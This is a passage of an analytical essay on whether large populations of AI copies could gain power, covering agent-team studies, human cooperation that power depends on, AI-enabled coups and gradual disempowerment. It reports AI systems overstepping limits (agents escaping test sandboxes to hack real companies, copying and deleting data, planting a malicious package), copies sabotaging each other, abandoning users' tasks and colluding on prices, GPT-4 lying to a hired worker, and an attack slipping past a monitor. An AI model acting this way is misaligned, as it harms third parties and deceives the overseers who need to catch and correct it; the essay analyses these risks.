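| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | Chose the problem, moved agents onto it, passed ideas between groups |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Dozens | 11 days | One researcher set priorities now and then |
| Fermat again (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | Supplied the 60 statements and 47 earlier results |
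| Finite simple groups (Axiom) | Dozens | 24 days | Wrote the initial plan and directed the agents |

### Why mathematics suits large numbers

Finding a proof can take centuries, but once somebody has written it in Lean, a computer can tell whether it is right. If one success is enough and a computer can recognise it, failed attempts cost money but do no other harm. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

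1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy succeeds independently with probability p = 0.0005, a single copy fails 1,999 times out of 2,000. The chance that at least one copy succeeds is 39% with 1,000 copies and 99% with 10,000.

Running more copies helps much less if the problem is far too hard for the model. If each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, 10,000 copies together have a one-in-100,000 chance. The attempts may also not be independent. If there is a one-in-five chance that the solution needs an idea no copy of this model would ever try, the chance of success can't rise above 80%, however many copies run.

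Large proofs also split into pieces. An agent that needs a smaller theorem can use another agent's proof without trusting that agent, because Lean has already checked the proof. Lean can't check whether a statement means what mathematicians think it means, so Anthropic's agents also checked each other's statements, and a separate program confirmed that the final theorem matched the standard version. Axiom's agents had to depart significantly from the published arguments in 34 places.

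Some parts of a task have to wait for others. A team at Tsinghua University used AI to prove four theorems from the same classification in Lean. Their network had 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of statements that each depended on the one before was 458 steps long. If every statement took equally long, even unlimited agents could finish only about 66 times as fast as one. The team's actual speedup from running independent tasks in parallel was 4.2-fold, China Science Daily reported, partly because they made changes that affected the whole network one at a time.

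Much of the work that suits many copies lies outside mathematics, in tasks where it is easy to check whether an attempt succeeded, such as speeding up a program or trying a stolen password. A bank has to protect every way into its computers, while 10,000 copies trying to break in need to find only one unprotected way, though the bank can also use copies to look for the same flaws first.

### When nobody can check the answer

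Suppose a finance minister asks 10,000 copies of an AI how much a tax reform would raise unemployment. No computer can pick out the best answer, so the minister averages them. The average will be very accurate if the copies make independent errors, but no better than a single answer if they all learned the same mistaken theory.

The important number is r, the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each copy's error has variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation, the average has an error with variance

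σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent opinions would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows that n copies are worth

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. At r = 0.1, ten copies are worth about five opinions, a hundred are worth nine, and 10,000 are worth ten. No number of copies would be worth more than ten. At r = 0.5 the limit is two.

Voting can make an error more likely. If each copy has a 60% chance of making the same error about a contract, a majority of a thousand copies will almost certainly make it.

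There is no single value of r for AI because it depends on the question, but there is good evidence that it is often high. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two *different* models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of one model have even more in common. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When a group of agents was free to build anything impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those working on similar projects ran into similar failures.

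Human advisers make correlated errors too. Economists read the same journals, and many of them missed the 2008 financial crisis. If their errors also had a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 economists would be worth only ten independent opinions. So on a question like the tax reform, copies aren't necessarily worse than people, but 10,000 of them are little better than a good committee.

A company can lower r by giving copies different information or instructions, as OpenAI did when it told some groups to prove the opposite of what others were trying to prove. Using models from several developers should also help, though the 60% figure suggests it helps less than one might hope.

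### Do teams beat a single agent?

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own research tests. But such teams used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the benefit may have come from doing more work rather than from working together.

*PACE* (2026) criticizes many studies for comparing a group of agents with one agent that answers only once. If five agents discuss a question and beat that single agent, part of the gain comes from having five tries. In 2025, Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues separated the effect of extra tries from the effect of discussion by letting copies vote without talking to each other. Voting alone accounted for most of the gain that other researchers had credited to debate.

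When studies give a single agent the same resources as a team, the team's advantage often disappears. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested three families of models on questions that require linking several facts. Single agents did as well as teams or better when both had the same number of thinking tokens, likely because an agent loses information when it summarises its thoughts for another. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team that had set roles such as planner. When both made the same number of calls to the model, the team scored 0.015 higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). Even when the team had two to three times as much compute, both scored 0.739.

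Whether a team does better than a single agent depends heavily on the kind of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with matched budgets. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could look into different parts of the question separately. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent.

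The size of the team matters too. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up a program for graphics chips or finding a way to attack a browser. A computer scored every attempt, and only the best score counted. The agents worked alone or in ten separate teams of ten, whose members could post notes to each other. On four tasks, the researchers also tried all 100 as one team.

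The ten small teams beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their best score was 27% higher on average. They also beat the single big team on all four tasks, by 8–30%. The big team did worse with 100 agents than with 64 on all four.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent tries will on average be about

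μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The second term grows very slowly, so a hundred tries are only a little better than ten. Cooperation raises μ, the average score. On a task about classifying data in a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 and a team of ten averaged 79.0. The best of ten agents working alone averaged only 69.1, so the team gained something from sharing that extra tries couldn't have provided. One big team gets any benefit from sharing but has only one try, so an early mistake can ruin the whole attempt.

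These results apply to tasks that a computer can score. A team of 10,000 that is no more efficient than a single agent can still be the only way to finish on time. One agent working at the same pace would have needed 100 years to do the work of the Navier–Stokes team.

### How teams fail

Anthropic had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines for about $20,000. At first there were many separate faults to fix, so each agent could pick a different one. Then they had to compile the core of the Linux operating system, and all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so for a while they achieved no more than one agent would have. The researcher solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, so that the agents could work on different bugs in the rest.

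Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. With older models, agents kept proposing conflicting changes and then abandoning them. Teams of 80 opened nearly a thousand proposals and completed few of them. Two newer models completed most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the newest model, Sonnet 5, combined a high completion rate with a lot of shared work. All the games were bad, and none ran at a playable speed.

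Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether groups could pool facts. Four agents had to make a choice, such as which candidate to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong candidate, but the agents' private facts, taken together, favoured the right one. One agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17–36%. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus found the same trouble in groups of people, who mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

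### Coordination costs for people and copies

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. That is 45 pairs for ten people and nearly half a million for a thousand. The computer scientist Fred Brooks used this in 1975 to explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The new people need training, and everyone spends more time talking. People may also make less effort in a group. In an experiment by the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, eight men pulling a rope together managed only about half the total they could pull separately.

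Copies don't slack off when others share the work, and a new copy can read the project's notes in a minute. But messages and shared notes both take up tokens and working memory. If every message in the Navier–Stokes project had gone to every agent, at 50 tokens a message, each agent would have read 135 million tokens, about ten times as many as it wrote.

Large teams need a way to limit what each agent reads. Anthropic's early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of what others had done. They succeeded with a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, says the platform keeps all the statements in one linked tree. An agent could look up which statements still needed a proof without talking to anyone. The team of 1,000 used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

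The evidence on managers is mixed. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, teams did worse when one agent assigned the work. In Anthropic's game experiment, naming one agent as chief executive made little difference. But the second Fermat project succeeded with one lead and 999 helpers, probably because the lead had a list of 60 statements to divide up and didn't have to guess which approach would work. When nobody knows the right approach, a manager who chooses a bad one can have the whole team working on it.

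### Whether copies share goals

Much of the worry about large numbers of AIs depends on them wanting the same thing. In 2010 the researcher Carl Shulman considered this in a paper on emulations, the digital human minds that Sotala called uploads. An employer could choose one very loyal emulation and copy it many times. Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of copies that put the group's goals ahead of their own survival, which he called "superorganisms". A copy willing to be deleted when its task was done would free its computer for something more useful. Such a group would have little trouble with traitors or rivals for promotion. Shulman thought this cohesion would make the group more dangerous if its values were bad, though it might also help solve problems that require worldwide cooperation.

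In his 2022 essay, Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that humans keep designing AIs that would cooperate against people, then argues that those AIs could win. He doesn't claim to show that AIs would cooperate this way, so his several hundred million copies are a threat only if a large share of them do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also count the ability to run many copies as an advantage, even for an AI that learned its goals by imitating people.

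Copies with the same weights can have different goals. If two companies are suing each other and both use the same model, each copy will try to help its own client. The copies are on opposite sides because they share a disposition to be loyal to whoever gave them the task. They would be on the same side if training had given them all a goal that didn't depend on their instructions, such as getting more computers for the model.

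Anthropic tested what happens when copies receive conflicting instructions. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. Some locked the others out of their accounts, or wrote programs, disguised as harmless, that kept shutting down the others' work. Across 120 runs for each model, most with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a forced victory or no settlement, while 98% with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

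The truces are encouraging for anyone who wants AI systems to get along, but less so for their users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies agreed to a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. Copies that can settle a conflict by ignoring their users' instructions might also be able to cooperate against their users.

In other experiments, agents cooperated without being asked to. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. In a different game, where players do best over time by cooperating, the copies all betrayed each other at the same moment and all did badly. Similar copies tend to act alike, but what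 they do may not help them as a group.

Some evidence also comes from outside such games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 in separate runs used public code repositories to coordinate. In another incident, an agent justified continuing a cyberattack on the grounds that its peers were doing the same. These incidents show that copies can find each other and work together when nobody has arranged it. However, the copies were pursuing tasks that people had given them, so the incidents aren't evidence that they had a common aim of their own.

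Developers have to take this into account because they often use one copy to check another's work. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied this arrangement in 2023 and pointed out that a copy trying to cheat might leave a hidden signal for the copy checking it. A weaker but more trustworthy model can reword the work before the check, which may remove the signal.

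### Shared weaknesses

A trick that fools one copy will usually fool the rest. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, an AI that plays Go better than any human. Their program played Go poorly overall, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by setting up an unusual circular pattern that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. A thousand copies of KataGo choosing each move by majority vote would probably have lost in the same way.

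A thousand human officials are less likely to all make the same mistake than a thousand copies of one model. A forged letter might fool one person, but the next might notice that the signature is wrong. If the officials are all copies, a letter worded to exploit a flaw in the model could fool every one of them. Copies can also fail together without an attacker. When Anthropic had agents share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, each chose to request a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

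The similarity between copies helps people trying to keep control of AI. If they catch one copy stealing passwords in a test, they have reason to distrust every other copy, whereas one dishonest official is weak evidence about the rest. They can also try the same test on a thousand copies with small variations, which they can't do with a human suspect.

A group of AIs could protect itself by including models from different developers, so that a trick that works on one is less likely to work on all. But those models would have been trained differently, so there would be less reason to expect them to have the same goals.

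## Finding whose cooperation AI would still need

A million copies of an AI that worked together perfectly could do much of the work that a human adviser has to recruit people for. But they would still be like a company that nobody outside has agreed to obey. Whether they could also manage without other people's consent depends on what they would need those people to do.

### Why rulers need other people

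Around 1550 Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, asked why whole nations obey a single tyrant who is often weaker than any of his subjects. He answered that a tyrant has only the power that people give him, so he falls as soon as they stop serving him, even if nobody fights him. In La Boétie's account, five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand hold posts under the six hundred.

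The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar argument in 1741. He wrote that the governed always have more force than their governors, so even the harshest government depends on opinion. A Roman emperor might force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to persuade his own guards.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed because its leaders did not persuade enough of their subordinates to cooperate. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they formally commanded nearly every armed man in the country. But the KGB's special forces refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days.

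Rulers can survive without goodwill as long as people carry out their orders, and much of that obedience is hardly consent. A soldier who hates the regime may obey because he expects the others to obey, and to arrest him if he doesn't. An unpopular government can therefore last for decades and then fall in a week, once people see others refusing.

Selectorate theory tries to explain how many people a ruler needs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in who leads, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the leader needs in order to stay. Leaders keep their coalitions with private rewards, such as money and posts, and with public goods, such as roads, that benefit everyone. A supporter who helps a rival into power can't count on a lasting place in the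 rival's coalition. If the selectorate has S members and the coalition needs W of them, the chance of a place is roughly

W / S

In a one-party state whose leader depends on 200 generals and officials out of a million party members, that is one in 5,000, so the 200 have good reason to stay loyal. In an election that takes half the votes to win, it is one in two. Private rewards for so many people would be too small to matter, so the candidates compete by offering public goods. (The political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that the book's statistics don't properly separate the size of the coalition from other features of democracy.)

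The finance minister can dismiss the ministry's chief economist without a struggle because she has no coalition of people whose jobs depend on her staying. Stalin's job also looked like office work, but thousands of people depended on him for their posts.

An AI could try to win supporters with money or useful advice, but it would have to convince them that it would keep rewarding them after it had won. Human usurpers have this problem too, but to a lesser degree, because they need soldiers and officials for as long as they rule, whereas an AI might later replace its supporters with copies of itself.

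### Office work and money

AI has reduced the need for other people most clearly in office work. Agents write programs and draft contracts, and in the second Fermat project 1,000 of them worked for more than a day without a researcher steering them. People still choose the tasks, supply the facts that nobody has written down, and deal with the failures, since even the newest models fall short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee. An AI running a ministry's paperwork would need far fewer officials than a minister does now, so fewer people could leak a plan or refuse to carry it out.

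Money is harder to get without people. An agent can spend from an account if the owner lets it, as the baker's agent does, but banks open accounts only for people and organisations they can identify. Cryptocurrency avoids this requirement, since any program with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. The chatbot hadn't earned the money, and its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept custody of the bitcoin.

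A less successful attempt came during one of the break-ins of 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register for a service. Anthropic reports that the model tried to pay for one using credentials for online payment companies, and also looked for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed. The model could not buy a number without somebody's account, but it found a free alternative.

An AI with money could hire people who don't know whom they are working for. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 asked a worker on an online job site to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight. A researcher helped it use the site, but the model came up with the lie itself. Hiring people this way gives an AI labour but no lasting authority over them, because each worker does one job for a fee and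 owes the customer nothing afterwards.

### Computers and electricity

People own the chips that AI runs on and have to keep them running. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on a cluster of 16,384 chips in 2024, the training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Most interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software restarted the training with little human help nearly every time, but technicians still have to replace burnt-out chips.

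If the technicians stopped coming to work, a data centre might keep running for weeks as its chips gradually failed. A power grid failure would stop it much sooner, since backup generators usually have fuel for only a day or two. Replacement chips come from a handful of factories, mainly in Taiwan. Those factories depend on specialised machines from the Netherlands and on suppliers in many other countries. AI can help design chips and schedule their production, but in 2026 it can't build or repair the factories.

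An AI that drove these people away would destroy the equipment it runs on, so they would have a great deal of leverage, provided they knew how the AI was using that equipment. But an electrician at a power station doesn't choose which programs the electricity runs, and a data centre's technicians seldom know what its customers are doing. An AI could therefore rely on their labour without needing them to accept its orders.

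### Robots and physical work

Robots could reduce that dependence, and in late 2026 they were improving very quickly from a low level. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them, and succeeded 96% of the time. A separate model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line.

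A 96% success rate is less impressive for a long job than for a single pick. If a repair takes 20 steps, each with a 96% chance of success, and the robot can't correct a mistake, it will complete the repair only 44% of the time (0.96^20). The same model does much worse at some tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and moved a hanging cup to a table in 75%, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%. Google's comparison model never managed the lid or the dustpan.

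General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which such models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then had to do it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A simulator leaves out worn joints, slippery floors and much else that can go wrong with a real robot. But a model that learned a physical job from its own notes could pass them to every robot running the same model.

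Robots are improving faster, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November. Language models now take the top two places, ahead of every system designed specially for robots. Playground, which runs the index behind these figures, also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. If the recent pace holds, it expects the best system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, at about $12 each.

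Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes an analyst who said in 1983 that a real market for personal robots was ten years away. The paper's experiments show another obstacle. Five recent Claude models nearly always behaved safely in written scenarios, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood what was around them. The small Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these aren't real-world rates, but nobody would trust robots with that record to maintain a power station.

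### Force

Some weapons no longer need a person to control every movement. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can follow a target by themselves after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. But people still build, arm, launch and repair these drones, and many more supply the army with fuel, food and intelligence. AI can also attack computers without soldiers, but it can't use a cyberattack to occupy a parliament building or guard a prison.

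Hume's emperor had to persuade his guards because they could refuse, but a machine refuses only if its training makes it. Google DeepMind released its robot model with a test called ASIMOV-Jailbreak, several hundred prompts that disguise a dangerous request to a robot as an ordinary one. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, one of the company's general models, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. That is encouraging as protection against outsiders, but it offers less protection against whoever controls the weights. They can retrain the model until it stops refusing, which the Soviet plotters could not do with the KGB's special forces.

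### Legal and popular acceptance

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister to deal with public contracts. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so the system was acting on Rama's authority even though it had a minister's title.

Company law raises similar obstacles. Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, requires directors to be human. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern suggested a way round such rules. A person could set up a limited liability company, a simpler kind of American firm, bound by an agreement to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resign as its only member. A court might well refuse to recognise such a company. If a court did recognise one, the software would in effect own property and could sue people.

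An AI can win popular acceptance without legal standing. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the model back for paying customers within days. Some users had grown fond of the model, which had a record of flattering them. An AI with a loyal public could be harder for its owner to switch off. But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and its admirers couldn't prevent it.

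The easiest way to notice that people matter less is to see what happens when they refuse, or simply stay at home.

| Kind of cooperation | Who can still refuse | What would signal a change |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Managers and staff who assign and check it | A large firm runs normally through a long strike by its office staff |
| Money | Banks, and the owners of accounts | Agents routinely hold funds that no person can freeze |
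| Computers and electricity | Chip owners, technicians, grid engineers | A data centre runs for a year without anyone entering it |
| Physical labour | Builders, drivers, repair crews | Robots repair other robots in ordinary workplaces, without remote help |
| Force | Soldiers, police, weapons crews | An army has combat units that need no people to launch, supply or repair them |
| Legal and popular acceptance | Courts, officials, voters | A court enforces an AI's decision against its owner's wishes |

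### A coup that needs fewer people

An AI with no ambitions of its own could still help a small group take over a state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AXRP's interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with coups that don't involve AI. These depend on persuading enough soldiers and officials to join in or at least stand aside. If AI can do those people's jobs, the plotters no longer have to persuade them.

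Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. The most direct is for a head of state to replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys the head of state personally, even against the law. Suppose the president of a country with an automated police force orders it to arrest the opposition. Human officers might ask for a warrant, and some would refuse or warn the victims, but machines loyal to the president would carry out the arrests.

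The second danger is a secret loyalty. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everybody. If the model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might eventually buy one of them. Inspecting the training data might not reveal the loyalty, as suggested by the experiment in which one model's preference for owls spread to another copy through lists of numbers. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about exclusive access. A few people with a far better model than anyone else's could use it to plan a coup or develop weapons, while the rest of the state had nothing comparable to defend itself with.

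Each of these shrinks what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition, so a leader who once needed 200 generals and officials might need only five engineers.

One objection is that armed forces would have to give up a great deal of control first. Officers have careers to protect and good reasons not to buy weapons that obey the president alone. Robots would also need to be much better than they were in late 2026. But a coup doesn't require a whole army. The Soviet plotters needed to take one building, and a few hundred reliable machines in the capital might have been enough.

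Another objection is that the victims would have AI too. Courts, parliaments and rival companies could use their own models to inspect military systems for hidden loyalties, and developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and his co-authors recommend measures like these. Such measures would help only if somebody other than the leader could check the training, and if several institutions had models of about the same quality. Most of the protection would be lost if a president could order a company to retrain its model in secret.

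A successful coup of this kind would leave a human in charge and the AI still taking orders, as LeCun expects. It would also remove the people who might later have stopped the AI. A ruler whose police, clerks and technicians are all copies of one model would have nobody else to send against it if it stopped obeying. The copies would have the same kind of power over the ruler that the Hōjō regents had over the shogun.

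### Institutions that stop depending on people

The other route requires no plotters or power-seeking AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies treat people reasonably well partly because they can't function without them. People influence them openly through votes and consumer choices. But a state also needs people to pay taxes, run its administration and serve in its army, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content even when there is no election.

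States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Such a government depends less on their taxes, and can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could have the same effect on states in general. If companies replaced their workers with AI, governments would tax AI profits instead of wages. They could then automate the police and the civil service, and lose much of their remaining reason to listen to citizens.

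Nobody would have to plan this. A firm that insisted on human managers might lose customers to one that didn't, and a country might automate its army because its neighbour had. The effects would also reinforce each other. People might ask the government to protect their jobs, but the companies gaining from AI would have more and more money to lobby the same government.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which politicians still formally decide, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A minister can ignore a human adviser because other people can do the adviser's job. If no official had the skills to run the ministry without AI, the minister could still reject a particular suggestion but would have little choice but to rely on AI for advice in general.

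Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that these accounts show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes things worse. In the past, people have organised against technologies that threatened them, and governments have changed course. People also react to what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the greatest upheavals may come from fear of advanced AI before it arrives.

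Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, and his objection is strongest for the early stages. A strike by office workers or a refusal by soldiers hurts an employer or a state while it still needs them. Once it doesn't, people can be just as angry but have far less influence. His argument is a reason to expect conflict, but it doesn't guarantee that people would win, especially if they waited until the robots worked.

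Pensioners are a better counterexample to the idea that people lose influence when nobody needs their work. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet politicians in democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Shareholders are in a similar position, since they can live on the profits of companies they have never worked for. Norway also suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. It had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and the oil money didn't make its government unresponsive.

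These groups do depend on officials, courts and police who respect their votes and property. Norway's citizens could still refuse to serve in its army or run its ministries, and pensioners' younger relatives could do the same in any country. If AI took over those jobs as well, the right to vote would depend on how the AI's makers had trained it and who could change that training. Norway is evidence that a state can stop needing some of its citizens' taxes and still listen to them, but there is no example yet of a state that needs hardly any of its citizens for anything.

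### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI systems repeatedly acted on outsiders' computers without anyone's permission. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that happened during tests of hacking skill. In each exercise, Claude was told to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target and that it had no internet access. A mistake in the set-up gave it access, and it broke into the systems of real organisations. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

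The four models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, assumed the exercise allowed the attack, and copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised the systems were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the exercise. Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most, put a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then got into a security company's database.

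In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The company changed its mind in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever explanation let them continue. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did, work with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise.

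OpenAI and Google had similar cases. PBS reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents had escaped a closed test and hacked another company without being told to. Forlini mentions a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google's Gemini models also broke into companies' systems. Google said that Gemini had stopped each intrusion after finding that the systems belonged to a real company. Willison noted that Google had known about the intrusions since July but did not disclose them until a newspaper asked.

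LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He said the agents' sandboxes, closed environments meant to stop a program from reaching anything outside, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs don't understand the basics of computer security.

On prevention, most of the evidence supports him. Anthropic also believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly closed, and experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed avoidable weaknesses in how people had built them. The companies had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. But poorly closed test environments can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving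 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took actions that nobody had authorised.

His claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is weaker. They were asked to solve an exercise, and nobody told them to attack real companies. Stuart Russell's warning about objectives that leave something out applies here. Better sandboxes would have kept these models away from the victims, but would not have made them any more likely to stop. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though only after writing that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

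The incidents show that an AI can gain access without authority. A clever adviser who wants another ministry's files usually has to ask somebody, who can refuse. These models reached outside systems without persuading any official, and some of them damaged or copied what they found. But this access fell far short of power. None of the models made anyone follow its orders or, as far as Anthropic could tell, tried to keep its access for later use. The victims could change their passwords and repair their systems, and the companies could end the tests.

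People can use that control only if they notice that something is wrong. When Anthropic ran one of its newer monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 attack, the monitor missed the attack because the attacker's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's first search also missed the Opus 4.6 break-in of January 2026, and the company found it only in August, while collecting records for an outside investigation.

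## Comparing AI with firms, states and civil services

LeCun compares an AI with one clever member of staff. Genewein and colleagues instead describe superintelligence as a system more capable than a large human organisation, and think it might emerge from a collective of many AIs. If AI is a population, then a single person, such as the finance ministry's chief economist, is the wrong comparison.

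Choosing the right human group to compare AI with is harder, because groups differ so much in power. A central bank with a few thousand staff has far more power than a crowd of eighty thousand in a football stadium, because it can make mortgages more expensive across the country. Writers on AI have mostly compared it with a company, a country or a civil service.

### Patel's automated firms

Patel doubts that a lone genius would gain much power, but he expects a great deal from groups. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay from January 2025, he imagines a company in which AIs do all the work and all the managing. His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. Patel replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an "AI Sundar", which could review every software change and handle every negotiation. A central copy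 would absorb what the others learned. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for that copy alone, because its decisions would be so valuable.

The company could also copy a whole team that worked well together, or even copy itself. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't multiply until they fill every market, and answered that they can't reproduce because they consist of people. Patel also cites the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because directing staff costs less than contracting for every job on the market. If AI makes staff even cheaper to direct, firms should grow much larger. Patel still doubts that one firm would take over the economy, because it would need profits and losses to correct its internal plans.

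He is only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms would work, and the evidence on agent teams supports his caution. His essay describes firms with almost no miscommunication, but Anthropic's agents overwrote one another's fixes and failed to share information that only one of them had. Thirty thousand copies of one manager would also share that manager's blind spots.

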